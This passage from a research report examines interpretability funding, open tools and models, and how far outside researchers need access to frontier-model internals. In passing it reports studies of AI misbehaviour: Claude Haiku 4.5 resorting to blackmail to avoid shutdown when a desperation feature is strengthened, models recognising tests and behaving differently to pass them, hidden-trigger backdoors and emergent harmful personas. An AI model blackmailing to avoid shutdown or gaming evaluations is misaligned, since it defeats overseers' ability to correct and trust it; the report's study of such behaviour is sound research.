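Adding these amounts together would not give a meaningful total. Only the first, DARPA's, is a budget for a programme devoted to explanation, and even that figure depends on which work is counted as explanation. Another DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, develops ways to guarantee that learning systems behave safely. DARPA described it as an outgrowth of its work on explainable AI, and including it would nearly double the agency's total for 2018 to 2020.

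Adding up the organisations' spending would also count some money twice. Open Philanthropy has given to both the Long-Term Future Fund and MATS, so a total for all three would count those grants once when Open Philanthropy gave them and again when the recipients spent them. The UK Alignment Project presents the same problem, since Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic both contribute to it.

Anyone calculating total spending on interpretability has to guess how much companies spend and what share of general safety grants goes to the subject, and to estimate how much of their time professors devote to it. Much of the work at natural language processing conferences came from academics whose universities also paid them to teach. Leaving out their salaries would make the field look far more dependent on donors and companies than it is.

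The order in which funders arrived is clearer than the amounts they provided. Military money was prominent from 2017 to 2021, when the main subject was explaining decisions to users. Philanthropic grants for mechanistic work became important from 2022, although some donors had supported AI safety since 2015. Large investments in interpretability startups began in 2025, when the American and British governments announced their new programmes. The older sources continued to provide money. NSF, for example, also pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives academics remote access to the internals of large open-weight models.

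### Did funders choose the questions?

Some researchers suspect that funding has influenced what academics study and what they call it. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations. The name also reflected DARPA's interest in psychology. The programme's managers later credited it with encouraging explainable AI research well beyond the teams it funded.

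DARPA did not invent the term "explainable artificial intelligence" or the subject. Michael van Lent and colleagues used the term in 2004 for a military training simulation, and saliency maps and LIME came out before DARPA's teams started work. The European Union adopted its data protection law in 2016, as DARPA was inviting proposals. The law and DARPA's program probably both contributed to the growth that followed, and their effects would be hard to separate.

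The case that Open Philanthropy promoted a particular approach is stronger. An Anthropic researcher wrote the description of interpretability that university applicants had to address, so one company's view of the field influenced which academic projects Open Philanthropy considered. The description was also specific enough that an applicant who wanted to improve explanations for hospital patients would have had trouble presenting that work as reverse engineering a network.

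But the donor seems to have chosen people who were already doing related work. Bau's group released ROME in February 2022, two months before the date of the award, and Fong had been publishing on explanations of image networks since 2017. Others had also come to see promise in mechanistic interpretability before the grants. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply to the 2021 call, reports becoming much more optimistic about it over the previous four years and gives Olah much of the credit. The grants may have let Bau and Fong hire more students, but probably did not change what they wanted to study.

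Money may have had more effect on the label "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the field's "financial and social context" encourages academics to call their work mechanistic. They point to millions of dollars in grants from charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They give no example of an academic who changed labels to win a grant, and such a motive would be hard to prove.

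Their other evidence suggests that students may matter as much as donors. They quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech as saying that people who have not yet started a doctorate are most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who wants to recruit them has a good reason to use the term, even without applying to Open Philanthropy. Only a small share of safety papers thank Open Philanthropy, which also counts against a purely financial explanation, though not decisively, because unsuccessful applicants may have used the term in the hope of a grant.

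Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that if the alignment community lost faith in mechanistic work, some of the funding would disappear but many researchers would continue. If donors left and academics kept both the label and the methods, money was probably not the main reason the academics had adopted them.

AI Forge could have a more direct influence, because every proposal has to address one of the published challenges. DARPA chose these after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, so companies and officials have helped to decide what the universities will research. AI Forge could also change what researchers call interpretability. DARPA includes the evaluation of AI-generated science, which few researchers would have done before, and applicants now have a financial reason to do the same.

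## Which tools and models were released and which stayed inside companies

Interpretability researchers need a model whose activations they can record, software to record them, and often a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained. Universities, nonprofits and a few individuals wrote most of the general software for looking inside language models. Companies supplied nearly all the strong models and the largest sets of autoencoders. The software has become much more open since 2021, but most leading AI companies still don't release the weights of their best models, the autoencoders trained on those models, or the training data.

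### Early explanation libraries

LIME and SHAP spread partly because their creators at the University of Washington released them as free Python packages in 2016 and 2017. Sharkey and colleagues group both with methods for explaining why a model made a particular decision. Neither method describes what happens in the layers between input and output.

Google released Lucid, a tool for looking inside neural networks, in early 2018. Anyone could use it to make feature visualisations like those Chris Olah's team published in *Distill*, and it came with notebooks that ran in a web browser. It also gave access to InceptionV1, the image network that the Circuits thread later studied. Google had trained versions of this network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that other researchers could also obtain. Outside researchers could therefore check a claim about a neuron, such as one said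 to detect cars, by finding it in the same network and seeing which photographs activated it.

Facebook released Captum in October 2019 for PyTorch, the company's framework for building neural networks. Captum provided saliency maps, versions of SHAP and several other methods through similar commands, so a user could run a few of them on the same prediction and check whether the results matched.

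### How a library reads or changes an activation

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example of what the newer libraries do. A researcher prompts the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B with "The truth is the" and wants to know what three of its neurons do.

The software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, which the model's layers process in order. The researcher picks one place in the network beforehand, in this case the neurons of a middle layer at the last token. When the computation reaches that place, the library either copies the activations so the researcher can read them, or overwrites them, here by setting the three neurons to 10. After an overwrite, the later layers use the altered numbers, and the model produces the opposite of what it otherwise would, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The weights stay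 the same, so the next run is normal.

PyTorch can already do this with "hooks", pieces of the researcher's code that run whenever the computation reaches a chosen component. The example takes six lines with hooks and three with NNsight, the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built at Northeastern University. Saving three lines matters little for a small model, but the work gets much harder when a model is spread over many chips, because the researcher's code has to find and combine activations from several machines.

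### From Garçon to TransformerLens

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Anthropic built for its own staff. It starts a server for any of the company's models and works out how many chips the model needs. Researchers connect from a notebook and send code to run at chosen points in the network. The code can process millions of texts on the server and return only the ten that most strongly activate a neuron, which is far faster than sending back every activation.

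Anthropic's team used a program called Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work. It had only about 1,000 lines of code, but it depended heavily on the company's model code and computing system. Anthropic published a description of the program and offered to talk to other laboratories that wanted to build something similar.

Neel Nanda, one of Garçon's co-authors, brought its design to the public after leaving Anthropic, when he wrote TransformerLens in 2022. In its early documentation, Nanda recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" as an independent researcher, and credits Garçon as the main inspiration. TransformerLens converts models into a standard format so that the same experiment can run on many of them, but the conversion makes loading slower. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B,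 compared with about 6 for NNsight.

Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain TransformerLens. Version 3.0, which TransformerLens (2026) announced in April, works with 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models. The project has had trouble paying for its upkeep. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge funding*, an appeal to donors while version 3.0 was in development, included $10,000 for Meyer, far less than investors have put into Goodfire.

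### Models released with their training history

EleutherAI released Pythia in April 2023 for studying how models change during training, which their final weights don't show. Pythia consists of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, or weights. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved at different points in training. The models were trained on public text in a known order.

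Checkpoints let researchers find out when an ability appears and whether a particular circuit forms at the same time, as Anthropic did for induction heads using its own models. Training data also lets them check whether a model recites a passage because the passage appeared many times in training. The Pythia team retrained some models from late checkpoints on text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and those models did better on tests of gender bias. Researchers with only the final weights could not run that comparison, because they would not know what text the model would otherwise have been trained on.

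In February 2024, the nonprofit Ai2 released OLMo's weights, hundreds of checkpoints, the training code and Dolma, about three trillion tokens of text. In 2025 Ai2 added OLMoTrace, which searches the training data for long passages that match a model's answer word for word. Barez and colleagues include OLMoTrace among methods for tracing behaviour back to data. A match shows that the model could have copied a phrase, but not that it did, since the same fact may appear elsewhere in different words.

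### Trained autoencoders for others to study

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of computing power, because the model first has to process an enormous amount of text to produce the activations. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features altogether. Making it required storing about 20 petabytes of activations, which few university groups could afford. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, required about 110 petabytes and covered Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It also included transcoders, which are trained to reproduce a layer's computation.

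Google DeepMind released this second set nine months after it made autoencoder research a lower priority. The release gave outside researchers their best materials for studying the method.

In June 2024 OpenAI published its code for training autoencoders, autoencoders for the small GPT-2 model, and a website for browsing some of the features it had found in GPT-4. It did not release the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. Outsiders could have done little with that autoencoder alone, because it needs GPT-4's activations as input and they could not get them.

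Both academic and company teams released autoencoders. Llama Scope, released in October 2024 by a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, has 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. In 2025 the company Goodfire released autoencoders for two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1.

Two other projects made these releases easier to use. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom developed from code written during a MATS fellowship, trains autoencoders and loads other people's in a common format. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, gives each feature a page showing the text that activates it and a suggested label. Visitors can strengthen a feature and see how the model's answers change, without writing code. The nonprofit Decode Research runs Neuronpedia and published the site's code in 2025.

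Chinese companies have contributed most by supplying models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have released weights for strong language models, which researchers elsewhere use routinely. Anthropic's fellows tested their message-level autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, and Nick Cammarata's audit of neurons at Goodfire used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, but a count of papers would not include Alibaba's contribution to either project.

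### Sharing one large model among many researchers

Researchers who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. At the usual two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, or at least eleven of the 80-gigabyte chips common in university clusters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Better open-weight models became available during that period, so the team suspects that researchers didn't use them partly because they were difficult to run.

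The National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF, is a public attempt to fix this. Northeastern runs it with a national supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NSF announced a $9 million grant for it. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, up from an initial $1.6 million, for work from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF therefore appears to be releasing the money in stages.

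A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop using NNsight. Before running the experiment, NNsight records its steps, such as "take this activation, set these three numbers to 10, save the output", as a graph and sends it to NDIF. NDIF keeps a copy of the model loaded, inserts the steps into a run and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. The changes affect only that researcher's run, so many people can use the same copy.

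Garçon lets users run any Python code on the server, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider unsafe for a shared model. They write that each Garçon user needs a separate copy, but Elhage and colleagues write in their own description of the tool that several users may share a server. Colleagues at one company can reasonably trust each other's code, but a public service has to guard against mistakes and abuse by strangers.

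Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF was faster than a dedicated machine for activation patching on models with three billion parameters or more. It also avoided the wait to load the model, which grew with the model's size. The tests used models with up to 66 billion parameters and don't show how long researchers have to wait when the service is busy.

By mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each. It marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means the larger two are loaded on request. The H200 machine has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and Llama 405B would fill most of it, so NDIF, a national service for very large models, probably can't keep two of the largest ones ready there at once.

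NDIF recruited testers for a system that swaps models in and out (NDIF, 2025), then began offering models on demand, including training checkpoints. The range includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Workbench, a browser version of NDIF's service for people who don't want to write code, has been in public beta since October 2025. The computing is free, but only researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator can use it, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Others can still run NNsight on their own machines.

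NDIF reports more than 110 published papers and 1,200 members in its online community. The paper count covers work done with NDIF or NNsight, so some may come from researchers who never used the shared computers. A better measure would be the number of experiments run on models too large for researchers' own laboratories, but NDIF's public pages don't give that number.

### A government tool for the largest open models

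In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens, an add-on for vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly. The institute needed to examine bigger models than existing tools could handle well. The announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, reports running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in about four and a half minutes on 16 high-end chips.

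The institute also compared how fast different tools record activations from a 30-billion-parameter model on one chip. Its own tool, vLLM-Lens, was about 11 times as fast as the current version of NNsight and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The test favoured vLLM-Lens because the institute had tuned it on the same computers, and a forthcoming version of NNsight roughly matched its speed on a single chip. vLLM-Lens is also more limited because it works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers studying individual attention heads would have to extend it or use another tool.

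According to the announcement, such large models are worth studying because earlier work found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognises tests and that Zhipu's GLM-5 behaves differently to do well on them, but did not find the same in smaller models. The tool came from a government institute and the models from Chinese companies, so this research didn't require any leading American company to open its models.

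### Circuit tracing: the method came out, Claude stayed in

Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method without releasing the models it studied. *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) describes the method. The team first trains a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. The transcoder replaces the model's feed-forward layers, creating a "replacement model" made of parts that people can try to label. The team then runs a prompt and calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. These calculations produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that may have led to the answer.

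The replacement model only approximates the original, so a graph can be wrong about what the original does. To check a graph, researchers change a feature's strength in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic used this method to test whether Claude used "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin".

Two months later Anthropic released code for making such graphs on open-weight models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) demonstrates the code on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library from Anthropic's idea and with mentoring from its staff, and Decode Research built the online viewer into Neuronpedia. The Gemma graphs relied on a model and transcoders that Google DeepMind, a competitor, had already released, and Anthropic's release would have been much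 less useful without them.

Outsiders could now trace their own prompts, change features and improve the code. They could also test the method itself. For example, a university group could train two transcoders on the same model and check whether they lead to the same explanation of an answer. If the explanations often differ, that would be a reason to doubt graphs of Claude too.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on Claude, because its weights are not public and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention releasing its transcoders. If an outsider finds that Gemma also works out the state before naming its capital, that shows the method can find such steps in another model, but it is only indirect evidence about Claude. Soon after the release, a user wrote in the OpenAI forum post *Anthropic open-sources AI thought-tracing microscope tool for graphing internal layers and meanings* that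 the viewer included Anthropic's Haiku model as well as Gemma. If so, people could presumably browse graphs that Anthropic had already made, but tracing a new prompt would have required running Haiku and reading its activations.

Published labels and diagrams are a poor substitute for that access. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied ten groups of transcoder features with similar descriptions. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 meant always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given the text that most activated each feature. Adding information about which later features each one influences improved the score to 0.381.

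Anthropic then applied the same idea to a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognised the test and refused. Strengthening one feature related to desperation made it resort to blackmail, while strengthening similar-looking features had no effect. An outsider could try the ranking technique on Gemma, but only people with access to Haiku's internals can check whether the feature does what Anthropic thinks it does.

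Companies have reasons to keep these parts private. A model's weights are valuable, and someone who has them can train away its safeguards. Thinking Machines suggests safeguards that survive such training as one of the subjects for its safety grants. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer NDIF-style access to a model's activations while keeping its weights secret. The idea seems technically sound, though the activations might help competitors copy the model.

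### Which layers have become more open

| Layer | What outsiders can use | What companies usually keep | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | TransformerLens, NNsight, SAELens, circuit tracing, vLLM-Lens | Tools tied to their own systems, such as Garçon | Much more open |
| Trained parts | Autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 | Those for Claude, GPT-4 and other closed models | More open, but almost only for open-weight models |
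| Weights | Llama, Gemma, gpt-oss, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Inkling | Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main models since GPT-3 | More open overall, still closed at the leading American companies |
| Training data | Pythia, OLMo | Data for almost every other strong model | A few important releases, otherwise closed |

The public availability of code has changed the most. In 2021 researchers outside Anthropic could read about its tool Garçon but not use it, and by 2026 free tools could handle models with a trillion parameters. Newcomers also have more help, such as the code notebooks released with Barez and colleagues' survey, which reproduce key findings through worked examples. Companies have little reason to keep this kind of code private, since code for reading activations reveals almost nothing about a particular model.

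Interpretability tools that are trained on a particular model, such as autoencoders, are of little use to outsiders who don't have that model's weights. Google DeepMind could release autoencoders for Gemma because Gemma was already public, but it has not released any for Gemini. More releases of this kind will help people study open-weight models, but not closed ones.

Outsiders have far stronger models to study than they did in 2021, but the most prominent models in interpretability research are less open than they were in 2018. In 2018, researchers could download both InceptionV1 and the photographs used to train it, and Google published the weights of BERT, which it had trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Anthropic's best-known findings since 2024 concern models whose weights nobody outside the company can inspect.

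Companies have been least open with their training data. Even those that release model weights, including Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have not published the full text they trained their models on. A researcher can find a feature for deception in one of these models and show that it affects the model's answers, but can't look up which documents the model learned it from.

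## Whether lack of access to frontier models limits outside researchers

Only Anthropic's staff can freely examine Claude's internals, and OpenAI and Google restrict access to their best models in the same way. How much this limits outside researchers depends on what they want to do. They have invented many of the field's methods on models that anyone can download. They have much more trouble checking what a company reports about its own model, and they usually can't study the internals behind a new model's behavior until an open-weight model behaves similarly.

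### What each level of access allows

Most outsiders have black-box access to frontier models, meaning they can send text and read the replies. White-box access also includes the weights and activations. Several levels of access fall between these two, and some kinds don't fit on the same scale.

| Access | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Testing how answers change with the prompt, and reading any visible reasoning | Anyone with an account |
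| Token probabilities | Measuring small shifts in what a model is about to write | Customers of some companies |
| Fine-tuning | Finding out what further training brings out in a model | Customers of some companies |
| Hosted activations | Probing, activation patching and steering on somebody else's computers | Users of services such as NDIF, for open-weight models |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus copying and editing the model | Anyone with enough hardware, for open-weight models |
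| Training data and checkpoints | Tracing behaviour to particular texts, and watching circuits form | Anyone, for a few models such as Pythia and OLMo |
| Unreleased models | Studying new behaviour before the public meets it | Company staff and a few outside testers |

Researchers can have one kind of access to a model without having another. Pythia comes with its whole training history but is weak by current standards, while an outside tester may get access to an unreleased frontier model but see only the text it produces. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. By a similar standard, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for its data.

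Hosted access can be almost as useful as having the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its weights. According to the paper, this permits every method that full access does, including mechanistic interpretability.

A company hosting a model might not have to reveal its activations. Bucknall and Trager (2023) point out in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing them, or switch off part of a model without knowing the values it held. The company could therefore run the experiment itself and return only the probe's accuracy or the model's changed answer.

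The labels for these levels vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning on a researcher's own data as "grey-box" access, but Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as de facto white-box access. When a company says it gave testers grey-box access, the label alone may not make clear which operations they could run.

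### The case that access is a serious limit

Casper and colleagues focus on audits, in which an outsider checks a system for dangerous or unfair behaviour. Their main argument is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular five-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²³ such phrases, so testers who only type prompts will probably never find the right one. Access to activations can help, as Anthropic showed in 2024 when its probes detected models with hidden triggers.

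Outputs can also mislead an auditor in more ordinary ways. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor may not be able to tell from the text whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. A hiring system could pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

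Several of the 2024 paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from better access. That doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong. They apply even more strongly to interpretability than to audits, because an auditor can learn a lot from a model's outputs, but a researcher needs its activations to find circuits.

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers in April 2023 and recorded how each team got access to the models it studied. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used openly available models and two used a mixture. None relied only on a company's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model.

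The sample exaggerates the role of internal models, because the search started with publications from Conjecture, Redwood Research and three large AI companies, then added papers that cited them. The sample also predates most of the strong open-weight models. The absence of API-only studies is more convincing, because the methods require more than API access.

They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said that access had determined which projects they pursued. One recalled "entire projects that we might have done" with better access. Another described trying to study how models keep track of what a name such as *x* stands for. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so the researcher wondered whether it was worth explaining how they did it.

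Missing information also caused trouble for one author, who explained a model's odd behaviour as an effect of training on human preferences and learned after publication that the model had apparently never had that training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are currently "generally unsuitable" for interpretability research and for evaluating and comparing models. It recommends that scientists not choose a closed model over an open-weight one just because the closed model scores higher.

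### The case that outsiders can manage without it

Delaney and colleagues thought universities might be particularly well placed to do mechanistic interpretability because, as they explained in a footnote, improving the techniques "does not require using the largest models" and the results are easy to publish. They were writing about techniques, while the researchers who complained most in Bucknall and Trager's interviews wanted to study abilities that only the largest models had, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

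*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access on different grounds. It argues that every audit should have at least this access, because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice, works regardless of what is inside the system, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access. This position is reasonable for auditing, but it doesn't help researchers who want to know how a model produces its answers.

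The other argument is that open-weight models keep improving, so outsiders can now examine far better models than the ones that frustrated Bucknall and Trager's interviewees. This is true, and several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models still trail the frontier.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the lag. It measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

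The gap between open-weight and frontier models shows no clear sign of closing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when its weights were released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

The estimated lag is often longer for particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks and found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the best recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry got a similar figure using Epoch AI's tests. The lag was also about seven months on assembling IKEA furniture, a test of visual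 reasoning listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

All these comparisons use closed models available to the public or to testers, but companies have better ones in-house. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, guesses that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. If so, an outsider working on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be six to nine months behind a company's own interpretability team.

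A lag in test scores is also weak evidence about any particular behaviour. Two models can have the same overall score even if one is better at mathematics and the other at following instructions. If a company's training method gives its model an unusual behaviour, that behaviour may never appear in any open-weight model.

### What researchers actually study

Most research uses models that lag the frontier by much more than three or four months. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list every model used in 74,029 papers on natural language processing from 2018 to mid-2026. The median open-weight model with a known size had eight billion parameters. Models with seven billion parameters were used in 12,198 papers, compared with 4,605 for models with 70 billion.

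Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which AISI has probed for signs of lying, has a trillion parameters, 125 times the median. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because models like it use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The median also comes from language research in general, where a small model is often adequate.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found a similar gap across the sciences. In 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times as large as the average new model, because many scientists had adopted big image networks such as AlexNet. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used.

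Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards studied weak models, even after better open-weight ones had become available. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods, started with four models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B.

Limited hardware, rather than the companies' secrecy, is the likelier reason that most outside researchers stay on small models. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly the use of each kind of model is spread across institutions, from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (a single institution does everything). In 2026 open-weight models above 70 billion parameters scored 0.90, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for small open-weight models and for closed ones. Researchers can use closed models through a paid API without special hardware, but they need a cluster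 or a host to run a large open-weight model.

Habit probably also influences which models researchers use. GPT-2 has well-known circuits, existing code and many earlier results to compare with. Der and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for their fellowship project at Anthropic, though the company could presumably have provided a larger one.

### Do findings on small models carry over?

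Findings from small models may not apply to large ones, because the two can work differently. *MIB* warns that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. Induction heads can't form in a standard one-layer model. Kimi K2.5 shows signs of recognising when it is being tested, which earlier researchers had not found in smaller models.

However, a model's architecture can matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models. Some had the older form of attention, in which every head keeps its own record of earlier tokens, and others had grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a record to save memory. In the models with shared records, a circuit tended to sit in one or two heads, stayed in the same place when the input changed, and stopped working when the researchers disabled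 those heads. In models of comparable size with the older design, circuits were spread out and hard to disrupt.

If this holds up, a small model with a design similar to a frontier model's may be a better guide to it than a larger model with a different design. But six models is a small sample, and models with different designs also tend to differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data, so attention may not explain the whole effect. The finding is also of little help with closed models whose makers keep the design secret.

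### Inventing methods

The history of the main methods supports Delaney and colleagues. Outside researchers tried sparse autoencoders on small Pythia models before Anthropic applied them to Claude. Barez and colleagues cite the two papers together as the work that brought the method to models with billions of parameters. Activation patching and the attention probes that Google DeepMind adapted for Gemini also came largely from work on models anyone can download.

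In these cases, a method transferred from open to closed models, and methods transfer more easily than findings. For example, training autoencoders might work well on both Pythia and Claude even if the two models share hardly any features.

Outside researchers are less likely to discover what goes wrong when a method is applied to a frontier model. Anthropic found the dead features in its largest autoencoder, and Google DeepMind found that its probes worked less well on long prompts. A university group with the hardware could now look for both problems in a large open-weight model, but it wouldn't have the real traffic needed to see which problems matter most to a company.

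### Checking what companies report

Outsiders can test a method much more easily than they can check a specific result about a closed model. For example, they can test Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on Gemma, an open-weight model, but they can't check whether a feature related to desperation makes Claude more likely to resort to blackmail, because that requires strengthening the feature inside Claude.

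Outsiders and insiders have sometimes studied different parts of the same problem because their access differed. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, none of them at OpenAI, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the team found a weaker version of the effect in open-weight models. Only OpenAI could look for the cause inside its own models. Its researchers then examined the internals of models with the same problem and found the "toxic persona" feature.

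Even the behavioural part of a result can become impossible to check once a company shuts down the model. Dong and colleagues looked at 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3% of them relied on at least one model that its maker had shut down, and 1,348 relied on closed models that had all been shut down. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version, so later researchers often couldn't tell which version to use, even if it was still available.

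Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can keep them, but outside researchers lose access to a version of a closed model if the company withdraws it. They then can't check interpretability findings about that version. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended that companies keep old versions available to researchers and say more about how they trained their models.

### Studying the newest behaviour

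The strongest evidence that lack of access limits outside researchers comes from behaviour that appears first in frontier models, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, worried that the model's low rate of deception might reflect its awareness of being tested. Apollo could notice this problem from outside. To find out how much it mattered, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic altered the activations that represented this awareness, and some of the misaligned behaviour came back.

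Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with the model, according to Charnock and colleagues. That might be enough time to test a ready-made probe, if the testers had the activations, but it is unlikely to be enough to build contrasting prompts, try several ways of changing the activations and rule out side effects.

Outsiders are similarly limited in checking Anthropic's investigations of the 2026 security-test incidents. A company can publish transcripts of what a model did and wrote, but outsiders who doubt the company's interpretation of the activations cannot analyze them independently.

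Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models did. Anyone who can use the models could measure this without access to their internals, by forbidding them to write out any steps and counting the right answers. But a researcher needs the model's activations to learn what it does instead of writing, which is what matters for continuing to monitor such models.

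Anthropic's general research on Claude has the same advantage. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's articles, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. Outsiders can look for a similar division in Kimi or Qwen, but if they don't find one, they won't know whether Anthropic was wrong or the models are different.

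Open-weight models shorten these delays but don't remove them. Kimi K2.5 apparently recognises tests too, so outsiders can now study test awareness directly without Anthropic's permission. But by the time they could, Anthropic had already used its own results to judge a model and had moved on to newer ones. A delay of a few months is not serious for science, but it makes the outside work too late to inform a decision about whether to release a model.

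### Ways of letting outsiders in

The existing schemes each solve part of the problem, and they differ in who decides what the public gets to read.

| Scheme | What outsiders usually get | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Company fellowships | Company mentors, money and mostly open-weight models | Largely the company, when the work appears on its own site |
| Government testers | Some unreleased models, often for a short time | The institute, presumably within its agreement with the company |
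| Contracted evaluators | Mainly outputs, sometimes with visible reasoning or fewer safeguards | The evaluator, within its agreement with the company |
| Hosted research services | Activations of open-weight models | The researcher |

Fellowships give less access than one might expect, since Anthropic's fellows mostly use models that are already public. The company also has a say in the result. The article by Der and colleagues lists Nick Turner as its editor, and he had co-written research in the previous month's issue of the same series. A laboratory may reasonably edit its own publication, but a fellow who found something embarrassing about Claude might prefer to publish elsewhere.

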